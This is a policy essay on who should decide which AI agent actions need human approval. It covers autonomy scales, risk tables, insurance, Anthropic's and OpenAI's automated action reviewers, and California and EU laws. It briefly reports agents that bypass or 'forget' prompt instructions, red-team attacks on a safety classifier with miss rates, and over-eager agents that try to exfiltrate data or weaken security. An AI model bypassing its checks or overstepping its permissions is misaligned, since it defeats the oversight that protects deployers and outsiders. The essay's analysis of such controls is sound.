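# Who should decide which AI actions need a human: builders, regulators or insurers

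## What the boundary is and who can set it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works out the steps towards a goal and takes them, using tools that connect it to other systems. For example, an agent with access to a payment system can issue a refund, while a chatbot can only answer questions about returns. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers, update records and buy things. Each of these companies has a boundary, which is a written or unwritten rule about which actions the agent may take alone and which need a human who will answer for them. People disagree about who should set this boundary: the companies that build the systems, government regulators, the insurers who cover the losses, or different parties at different levels of risk.

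Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent for customer-service chat. The agent can look up an order, refund $40, refund $5,000, delete a customer's records, and commit the shop to a contract with a haulage firm. Most people would let the agent look up orders, and would want somebody to read the contract before it binds the shop. Refunds and deletions are harder to decide, and looking up an order is riskier than it seems.

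### From approving every step to reading the log

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe agents by the role each agent leaves to the user. They define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to run without its user, and treat this as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent may have to ask before each step, while one that can only call a calculator may run unattended all day. Their worked example takes a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI through five levels. The same levels can be applied to the furniture shop customer who wants $5,000 back for a damaged kitchen.

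At level 1 the user is an operator. A shop employee runs the case, deciding what to check and in what order, and has the agent pull up the delivery record or draft a reply. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The employee and the agent divide the work from a shared plan, and the employee can take over the agent's part at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who may not be able to take over. The agent runs the case and asks for the employee's opinion (does the shop accept photographs as proof?), and the employee can comment, pause the agent or request changes. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent handles everything until it gets stuck or reaches an action that the shop has marked as consequential, then asks for a yes or a no. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch that stops the whole agent, but the $5,000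 may well be gone by then.

Human approval, where a person must agree before the action happens, defines level 4, though the lower levels include it too. Level 5 is full automation. The scale has no level for human monitoring, where the agent acts while a person watches and can step in, because the observer at level 5 can't correct individual actions and can only shut everything down. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adapts the scale to four steps and has much the same gap. At its last step, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

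The gap matters because experienced users seem to move towards monitoring. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, though users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt for those reasons are certainly watching, but they might not catch a harmful action.

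The scale needs two adjustments to fit the furniture shop. First, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and in their example that person also oversees the work. In customer service, the customer makes the request, but the approver has to be someone on the shop's side, because a customer who asks for a $5,000 refund has an interest in approving it. Second, the boundary applies to actions, and a single level for the whole agent is at best shorthand, because one agent can operate at several levels at once. The shop might run lookups and $40 refunds at level 5, put large refunds and deletions at level 4, and keep supplier contracts at level 1.

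### What makes an action risky

IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact. Impact involves three separate questions: how large the loss is, whether anyone can undo it and who suffers it. The entries below are rough judgments about an imaginary shop.

| Action | Chance of error | Size of one loss | Can the shop undo it? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Low | Usually nothing; a stranger's address if the agent opens the wrong order | No, once someone has read it | The other customer |
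| Refund $40 | Moderate | $40 | Rarely worth trying | The shop |
| Refund $5,000 | Low | $5,000 | Sometimes, if it acts fast | The shop |
| Delete records | Low | Hard to put in money | Yes with a backup, otherwise no | The customer, then the shop |
| Commit to a supplier | Hard to estimate | Up to the value of the contract | Only if the supplier agrees | The shop, perhaps the supplier |

No column ranks the five actions in the same order as the others. Take the two refunds. If the agent makes 10,000 small refunds a month and gets 3% of them wrong, the shop loses 300 × $40 = $12,000. If it makes 20 large refunds and gets 1% wrong, the expected loss is 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000. Each large refund carries an expected loss of $50 and each small one of $1.20, so a manager who thinks about single actions will put the human on the large refunds, while one who reads the monthly accounts will worry about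 the small ones. (Whether review pays at all also depends on what the reviewer costs.)

The order lookup changes no data, but if it shows one customer another's address, nobody can undo the disclosure, and the person affected took no part in the conversation. IMDA and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* both count read-only access as less dangerous than the power to modify data. The guide advises product teams to rate each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk by read or write access, reversibility, the account permissions it needs and its financial impact. IMDA treats access to sensitive data as a separate risk factor, which covers cases like the disclosed address. When Anthropic had its Claude model score groups of similar agent actions for risk from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while trading cryptocurrency autonomously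 for profit averaged 2.2. These scores are a model's judgments, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, but they do show that being read-only is a poor test of whether an action is safe.

Whether an action can be reversed often depends on the system around it. A mistaken deletion is a nuisance if the shop keeps deleted records for 30 days, but otherwise a customer may lose the proof of purchase for a ten-year guarantee.

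One party can't make a contract reversible in that way. IMDA lists contracts and sales among the actions that are hard to reverse, because they trigger later obligations, and American state law gives this view some support. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, a section of that state's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, lets the electronic agents of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* has the same wording. So the shop can't count on getting out of the haulage contract by pointing out that no human read it.

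Anthropic examined 998,481 actions that its customers' agents took through its programming interface and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. It found signs of some human involvement in 73% of the actions. Both figures rely on Claude's own classification of one provider's traffic. Nearly half of that traffic was software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, and at most a few percent was customer service, so a shop should be cautious about applying either figure to its own agents.

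Companies tend to leave the last column of the table out of their own scales. OpenAI's four criteria don't include it. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then let the agent resolve 60% of requests alone, required an engineer's signature for 30%, and kept the agent away from the remaining 10%. Leaving the column out is sensible for a company's own IT desk, since the company bears nearly all the losses. The omission becomes serious once an agent acts on outsiders, because even a careful, honest company that weighs only its own losses will automate too much wherever customers or strangers bear them.

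### The parties and the insurance contract

The builder is the company that develops the AI model or the product made from it, and these are often two different companies. The furniture shop might buy its agent from a software firm that pays to use an AI laboratory's model. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. IMDA's map of the supply chain also lists platform and tool providers separately, but IMDA says deployers remain accountable for what their agents do and advises them to set out each party's obligations in their contracts.

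Each layer can move the boundary. The laboratory does it through training. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to stop and ask when a task is ambiguous. The software firm does it through default settings. If its product arrives with a $100 refund cap, many shops will still have that cap a year later, though any shop can raise it. OpenAI recommends human oversight for cancelled orders, large refunds and payments "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but doesn't say whose confidence counts or how to measure it.

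The regulator and the court are outside this chain. The regulator can impose rules on every firm in a market, and the court decides after a loss who owes what to whom. The underwriter decides for the insurer whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions.

An insurance policy is a contract in which the insurer takes on part of a customer's possible losses in return for a fee, the premium. Suppose the shop pays $15,000 a year for cover against its agent's mistakes. The policy sets conditions that the shop must meet, such as having an employee approve every refund above $500. It has a limit, the most the insurer will pay, which here is $1 million. It also has exclusions, which are kinds of loss it doesn't cover at all. If these include losses from contracts that the agent makes with suppliers, the insurer won't pay for losses on the haulage contract. If an employee stops reading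 the requests and approves 300 mistaken refunds of $5,000 each, the shop loses $1.5 million. The insurer pays $1 million of that and the shop bears the rest. If a manager had switched off the approval step in the spring, the insurer might refuse to pay anything. The premium for this kind of policy covers a whole year of activity, though under some proposals underwriters would price single actions.

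### Four powers

"Who decides?" can mean at least four things. Setting the boundary means writing a rule, such as a shop's requirement that a person approve refunds above $500. Applying it means deciding a particular case, as when an employee looks at the damaged kitchen and clicks yes. Checking means finding out whether the shop keeps to its rule, by sampling logs or testing the agent. Paying means bearing the loss when the rule fails or somebody ignores it. The employee only applies the rule. She didn't choose the $500 limit and doesn't audit the logs, so it would be odd to say that she governs the agent, even though a company might describe the arrangement as "a human decides."

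When a rule is vague, the model applying it also sets part of the boundary. Ordinary code can enforce a $500 threshold, but an instruction to ask before "consequential" actions leaves the agent to judge which actions those are, and Feng and colleagues list that as an open problem. IMDA advises enforcing approval for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, through system controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

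Sometimes nobody deliberately sets the boundary. In *What Decision Rights Should AI Have?*, an opinion piece for Insurance Thought Leadership, Matthew Arthurs, who manages technology programmes in regulated industries, claims that most insurers who adopt AI never explicitly decide which decisions the model makes. Instead, he says, the boundary depends on whoever is configuring the software that day. Arthurs gives no figures to support "most", but the mechanism is plausible, and it would make the builder's default the real rule in many firms.

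Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which show how a body that checks a boundary can end up setting it. A developer would submit its agent with evidence that it runs at, say, level 4 and no higher, and an outside body would test the claim and issue a certificate for that level. Giving the agent a new tool could void the certificate. The issuer might be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. As long as certificates are voluntary, the issuer only checks. If a law or an insurance policy required one, the issuer's interpretation of level 4 would become binding.

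The deployer begins with all four powers, and each proposal for reform moves some of them to someone else. A regulator usually takes over setting and checking the boundary but doesn't pay when the rule turns out to be wrong. An insurer can set the boundary through its policy conditions, check it through audits, and pay for losses up to the policy limit. A builder sets the boundary through training and defaults, and how much it pays depends on its contracts and the courts. A court mostly decides who pays, though a ruling that a shop was careless to let an agent sign contracts would also set a boundary for the next shop, perhaps years after the first contract.

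Supporters of letting builders set the boundary argue that the companies making these systems know best what the systems can safely do, and can adjust the boundary as fast as the systems change. Those who prefer regulators answer that no company should choose how much risk other people bear, and that only public law binds careless firms as well as careful ones. Those who favor insurers argue that they have a reason to set the boundary in the right place because they must pay for failures, and that they can charge more to firms that want it looser. A fourth position divides the authority by risk. Builders and deployers would decide on small, reversible actions, while insurers and then regulators would have more say as the possible harm grows and affects more outsiders.

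## The case for letting builders decide

Builders argue that they know more about their agents than regulators or insurers do, and can respond faster. A company that runs an agent for hundreds of thousands of people can watch how it behaves, count its mistakes and change a default within days. A regulator has to ask for that data, and an insurer may learn of a failure only when a customer files a claim.

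Anthropic's usage study illustrates how much a builder can see. The company could measure how long Claude Code worked before each stop. The median was about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise continued smoothly through new model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models can't fully explain it and users' growing trust probably contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concluded that people were giving agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

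In the same study, Anthropic argues against fixed external rules. If experienced users do move from approving each step to monitoring, as the study's figures suggest, a law requiring a person to approve every action would make them work the way beginners do. Anthropic says such a law would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and wants policymakers to ask whether a person is in a position to notice trouble and step in.

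This evidence comes almost entirely from programmers, who can run code and see whether it works before they release it. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Its default settings also required approval at the time, so new users approved each action partly because they had to. Among the agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed signs of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step gets less practical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may take on the harder work. If the first explanation is right, people supervise less when there are more steps to check.

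The argument from knowledge favours the company that makes the product, which may not be the one that makes the model. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code because it makes that product. When another company's agent calls Anthropic's models, Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong together or whether a person checks the result later. The software firm that built the furniture shop's agent probably knows far more about refunds than the lab whose model it uses.

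### How Anthropic moved a default

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released as a research preview in March 2026, is an example of a builder deciding which actions need a human. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing default, which asked the user before every file change and shell command, "purposefully conservative". Users had to turn auto mode on, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything valuable.

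Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already chosen another default might be asked whether to switch, and defaults set by a Team administrator did not change. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan had to opt in for the time being, so that their administrators could review the change. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. By late November Anthropic listed it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, although organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval.

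Anthropic's main reason for the change was that many users had already stopped reviewing. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules to let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. The company also cites an experiment in which automatic review stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. If those figures are right, the default was much less strict in practice than it was designed to be, and the realistic alternative to auto mode was often no check at all.

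Users change a strict default because it interrupts them. A looser default rarely does, so fewer users have a reason to look for the setting. A builder that loosens its default therefore probably decides for more of its users than one with a strict default, even though every user can still change the setting.

The October extension has less published evidence behind it. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the data it published was about Claude Code. Anthropic had warned in its February study that results from a programming tool might not carry over to other kinds of work, and people use Claude's apps for many things besides programming.

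### What replaced the approval prompt

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks for rules written by the user or the organisation, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder then mostly go ahead without further review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which uses the user's messages and Claude's proposed action to decide whether the action may run. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and either looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

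By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks releases to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, grants of access permissions, external transfers of sensitive data, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. These rules are similar to the tests in the furniture shop's table, except that the classifier has to judge reversibility and reach case by case.

The user can lift most of these blocks, but only by asking for the specific action. Anthropic gives the example of a "force-push", which overwrites a project's shared version history. The user has to ask for it explicitly, as in "force-push this branch", because a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it. This returns the decision to a person when it matters, provided they understand what they are asking for.

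A smaller category of actions is blocked however the user asks. The built-in example is data exfiltration, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. Someone who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add other actions to the category.

Claude Code also goes back to asking the person if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the action Claude Code asks about. Neither users nor administrators can change the two thresholds. When an agent runs unattended, the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude carries on with the rest of the work.

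Anthropic still tells users to review for themselves any high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It says auto mode can't eliminate risk because it relies on classification. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks in a two-week pilot. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately hard, so 7% is a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary work, but the result doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch every attack.

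The advice makes sense even if people are mediocre reviewers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an engineer's check of a database change costs the furniture shop $20, and a botched change could cost it $2 million. The check pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than one in 100,000. A $1 check on a $40 refund has to lower the chance of error by 2.5 percentage points to break even. If 3% of refunds are wrong, the reviewer would have to catch about 83% of the mistakes. An engineer who reviews two database changes a week may also pay more attention than one who has already clicked through fifty prompts that day.

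### Who can change the setting

A builder that ships a default still leaves several decisions to others. In Claude Code, an organisation's administrators can choose another starting mode, turn auto mode off for everyone, require a person's approval for particular commands, and specify which internal systems the classifier should treat as trusted. They can even replace Anthropic's built-in rules completely, including the rule against data exfiltration, so the "always refused" category is also a default, though an unusually firm one. Anthropic advises anyone who replaces the rules to review every one first.

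Employees have some power, though less than administrators. They can't remove a rule that the organisation has set centrally, but their own exceptions can override its ordinary blocks. Anthropic acknowledges that this is "not a hard policy boundary". A company that wants a fixed limit has to forbid the action outright in its central settings, where no employee can override it. An administrator who didn't know the difference could mistake an ordinary block for a fixed limit.

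Anthropic also keeps some power. Organisations that retain the built-in rules receive changes to them with each software release, and the company can temporarily turn auto mode off from its servers, in which case sessions start with manual approval. If a serious fault appeared, Anthropic could withdraw the mode from its customers the same day, and it's hard to imagine a regulator or an insurer acting as fast.

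*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three customers use these controls. Vorwerck wrote the article for Anthropic, which had a clear incentive to choose satisfied customers, but the limits they put on auto mode are still informative. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, set his own copy not to approve actions that communicate with other people, such as emails and Slack messages. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. Chad Kunsman, who works at the software company Gusto, said that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." He turns auto mode off for production systems and checks each action by hand.

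Kunsman worries about the size of the loss. Magnussen and Zhou add a human check when an action reaches someone else, even if a mistake would do little harm. Both had to set that boundary themselves. A builder could hardly have set it for them, because the right place for it depends on their relationships with colleagues.

### The comparable rule at OpenAI

By contrast, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which its programming agent, Codex, has no network access and works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that typically covers only the current project. Codex has to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional setting that sends those requests to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user, without expanding the sandbox.

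*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's case for automated review, which is much the same as Anthropic's case for auto mode. It argues that frequent approval requests annoy people, who then give the agent unrestricted access or write very broad permissions. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Under manual approval, a person would have faced requests for the other 720. The automated reviewer handled them instead and approved 713. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

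It is harder to know how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, because nobody has a list of the right answers for real traffic. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tested the reviewer on constructed cases. It correctly refused 90.3% of the cases where an over-eager agent tried to transfer data, weaken security or do something irreversible. They warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. OpenAI gives an organisation's review policy precedence over an individual's. It is stricter with its own staff's agents than its product requires, making them stay inside the sandbox and seek approval before contacting unfamiliar internet domains.

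The two companies agree that a second model can take over most approvals and that three refusals in a row should stop it. In the spring both still sent approval requests to a person by default, but Anthropic changed its default in August. An advantage of leaving the decision to builders is that customers can compare the two designs and choose between them. A single national rule would have required choosing one design before anyone had tried both.

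### Earning autonomy

Builders often justify these changes with what the safety literature calls graduated or earned autonomy. An agent starts under close supervision, which people relax for a type of action once the agent has a record of doing it reliably. The furniture shop might at first have an employee approve every refund and count the agent's errors. If few of the refunds under $40 are wrong after a few months, the shop lets the agent issue those without approval and keeps reviewing the rest. The shop requires approval again if errors increase or the builder replaces the model.

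Under this principle, builders and deployers have different duties. The builder creates the points at which the agent must pause and ask, the screens on which a person decides, and automated reviewers that help. It also uses the agent's record to judge when fewer approvals are safe, so no level of autonomy is permanent. The deployer chooses among these tools for its own work, from approval before each action to a review of the whole batch afterwards, based on how risky, reversible and complex the action is. When agents hand tasks to other agents or across companies, whoever runs the coordinating system has to maintain oversight throughout.

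The length of the record an agent needs depends on how rare and how costly its errors are. If an agent handles 300 refunds without an error, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free refunds. A shop that makes 20 large refunds a month needs 15 months to reach even 300, and by then the builder may well have replaced the model, making the earlier part of the record worthless.

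The best argument for letting builders decide may be that they can pool records from many customers. With 1,000 such shops, the software firm sees 20,000 large refunds a month and could collect 300 within a day. It can then offer every shop a setting that no shop could have justified from its own records. But an agent that is right 99.9% of the time across all shops may do much worse in one that sells antiques, where photographs of damage are hard to judge, so that shop needs to track the agent's accuracy on its own refunds.

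Pooling helps less with rare disasters. Thousands of uneventful sessions reveal little about an error that happens once in ten million actions and destroys a company's data. The builder can't let such errors happen in order to count them, so it has to rely on artificial tests like Apollo's, whose results depend on how well the testers imagined the danger. An agent can earn the right to make small refunds through its record, but when an action's worst outcome is ruinous, the builder has to judge whether to allow it with little direct evidence.

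### When the user bears the loss

The builders' argument works best for someone like a freelance programmer who uses Claude Code on her own project. She knows what her files are worth and whether she has a backup, and she bears the loss if auto mode deletes a week's work or approval prompts take up an hour of her day. Anthropic knows more about how often the classifier fails, but she knows more about how much harm a failure would do her. Letting Anthropic set the default and the user change it draws on both kinds of knowledge. A regulator would have little to add beyond making sure that Anthropic describes the error rates honestly.

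Her choice has to be a real one, though. If a default changes with a week's notice, mainly the people who read the notice get to choose. Someone who sees a message at the top of a session and carries on has agreed only weakly, particularly if they don't know what a force-push is.

When an employee picks the setting, the company bears the loss of a database. Administrators act for the company, so they can handle this by forbidding employees to use the looser mode. Splitting the decision among builder, deployer and user still works reasonably well in this case, as long as someone at the company understands the settings.

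Letting builders decide works much less well for the furniture shop's customers. The software firm picks a default, the shop accepts or changes it, and the customer whose address reaches a stranger had no say in either decision. The builder may know precisely how often such disclosures happen, but it can't infer from that rate how many the affected customers would accept. Builders can reply that a careful company protects outsiders too, and some of Anthropic's default blocks do so, including the ones on disclosing personal data. But the shop can loosen the rules on what its agent may disclose without asking its customers.

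## The case for letting regulators decide

The customer whose address the furniture shop's agent showed to a stranger had no say in the agent's settings, but she can vote. The main argument for regulators is that they answer to people like her as well as to the shop. ("Regulators" here means the legislatures that write the rules as well as the agencies that enforce them.)

Suppose checking what the agent discloses would cost the shop $20,000 a year. The check would save the shop $5,000 in complaints and lost business and spare its customers $50,000 in harm. A shop that counts only its own money would skip the check, but a regulator that counts everyone's losses would require it. A court could make the shop pay for the harm afterwards, but if 500 customers lose $100 each, hardly any will sue.

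Some losses can't be given a price. An employee whom an AI system wrongly flags for theft may lose her wages, and also the chance to explain herself to someone who could change the outcome. Supporters of regulation treat that chance as a right, which she would keep even if the system made fewer mistakes than managers do. Upholding the right can cause harm. If managers wrongly fired three in every 1,000 employees and the system only one, handing every decision back to managers would mean two more wrongful firings per 1,000 employees. Having a manager check the system's decisions is a less harmful way to uphold the right. A legislature has the authority to make that trade-off on employees' behalf, and it's hard to see where a builder or an insurer would get it.

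Competition is another reason to want a public rule. If two shops each earn $2 on an order and a human check costs 50 cents, the shop that drops the check can cut its prices, and its rival has to follow or lose customers. Both owners might prefer to keep the check, and a legal minimum lets them do so without being undercut by a law-abiding competitor. Voluntary promises are weaker protection. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made a "morally binding" agreement with the Trump administration to take responsibility for the safety of their own AI. No court can enforce that agreement, whereas a state official can enforce the California law that Newsom signed the next day.

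Regulators also have to decide in public. The Californian law passed the state Assembly by 53 votes to 14, and anyone can read who supported it and why in *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. When Newsom vetoed an earlier version, he gave his reasons in a letter, and the bill's author used them to write the next version. Anthropic also explained its change of default, but a user who disagreed could only change the setting or switch to another product. Public procedure also gives organised opponents many chances to weaken a bill, and this one lost several of its stricter terms on the way.

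### Naming the decisions

A law can set the boundary most plainly by naming decisions that a machine may not make alone. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", does this for firing and discipline. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. When the output is the main basis for disciplining or firing employees, the employer must tell them so in writing, and they can ask for a description of the data the system used about them.

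The Act doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts litigation over what it means. Suppose a warehouse's software scores 600 employees, and a manager reads the files of the 30 with the lowest scores and fires ten of them. She would say she relied on the files, but the ten could answer that she would never have opened them without the scores. If a court agrees with her, the warehouse didn't have to corroborate the scores or notify the ten.

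Once somebody shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must show that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees, but one who gets no notice may never learn that a system was involved. The clause also refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a leftover from a draft that covered workers whose accounts a platform closes. An employer might therefore argue that the burden doesn't shift when it fires someone.

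The duty to corroborate is also weaker than it sounds. In June the bill still required the reviewer to carry out an independent investigation, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The final Act lets the reviewer use either the data that went into the system's output or other supporting information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. (TechRadar's report that reviewers must bring their own evidence is wrong.) National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. Her file would show that she was on protected leave, but a reviewer could reread only the timecards, confirm that she was absent, and call the output corroborated. A court might demand more, but the wording gives a hurried employer a reasonable defence.

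Newsom had vetoed a much broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that it would have covered nearly every decision about work, including hiring, promotion and the assignment of tasks, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. Employers would usually have had to give notice both before and after using a system. Newsom objected that this burdened companies using "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to the bill's limits on customer ratings, which he thought were a useful way to reward good employees. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that the state's privacy agency was about to issue rules on the same subject, and Newsom wanted to see how well they worked first.

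AB 1979, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947, uses professional licences to identify which decisions need a human. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) forbids hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to let AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional. Licensing law already listed dangerous medical acts, so legislators didn't need to write a new list. If the state later lets unlicensed staff do a task, AI may do it too.

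The Act's other main rule became weaker with each draft. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that in early April the bill banned AI from any task that replaced a professional's judgement. By 23 April, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), it required a professional to exercise independent judgement before approving a decision based on AI output. The final version requires "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement. A doctor arguably retains that ability even when accepting 200 recommendations in a row without reading them.

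Europe has had a similar rule for much longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan would normally count, but a refused $40 refund probably wouldn't. Companies may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often brings in a human after the decision, if the person asks, while SB 947 requires one beforehand.

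The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could have an employee click "confirm" on whatever the system recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice. The phrase "draws strongly" is similar to California's "primarily relies" and about as vague.

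In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal would have let companies justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that this weakened a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October, and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a final text, which could still differ from both proposals.

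### A standard that varies with the risk

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires builders to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system can usually act without human approval if somebody who can step in is watching. Article 14 sets a minimum number of approvers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt some police and border work.

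The Act counts only certain systems as high-risk, including those used for hiring or credit scoring and those that serve as safety components in products like lifts and medical devices. The furniture shop's refund agent isn't among them, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it in Europe. The article would apply if the shop let the same agent judge whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

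The software firm would then make the first choice about oversight. As the provider under the Act, it must identify the oversight measures, build in those it can and tell the shop how to carry out the rest. The shop, as deployer, must follow those instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it decides how to organise them. The firm could instruct the shop to have an employee read every refusal of credit, or only one in twenty. It could probably defend either instruction as "commensurate" unless somebody with more authority disagreed.

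Under the EU AI Act, a standards body will often decide which AI actions need a human. CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations, are writing technical standards for the Act. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted is legally presumed to comply. Engineers from industry do much of the drafting, and voters can't remove them. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider also assesses its own compliance before selling the system. National authorities can investigate later and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

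Under Article 14, companies still make most of the decisions about which AI actions need a human. But the software firm must consider the risks to borrowers' rights as well as its customers' costs, and must be ready to justify its choice to an authority. This partly answers the complaint that builders weigh only their own losses. It also makes use of the builder's knowledge, which a fixed list of forbidden decisions doesn't.

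The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the standards weren't ready. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained in March that the EU had separated the AI Act changes from its wider data-law package to extend the deadlines in time. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

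### Approval before every action

California's SB 833 would have gone much further than either approach. It covered state agencies that use AI to operate or control access to critical infrastructure, such as dams, power and transport. A human would have had to monitor each system in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) describes a use of AI that shows the difficulty. California's transport department has tried AI that adjusts traffic signals to the flow of cars. If such a system ran 100 junctions and changed each one every 90 seconds, it would take 4,000 actions an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each could approve 360 an hour, so the department would need at least twelve people on duty at all times, and cars would have to wait for each approval.

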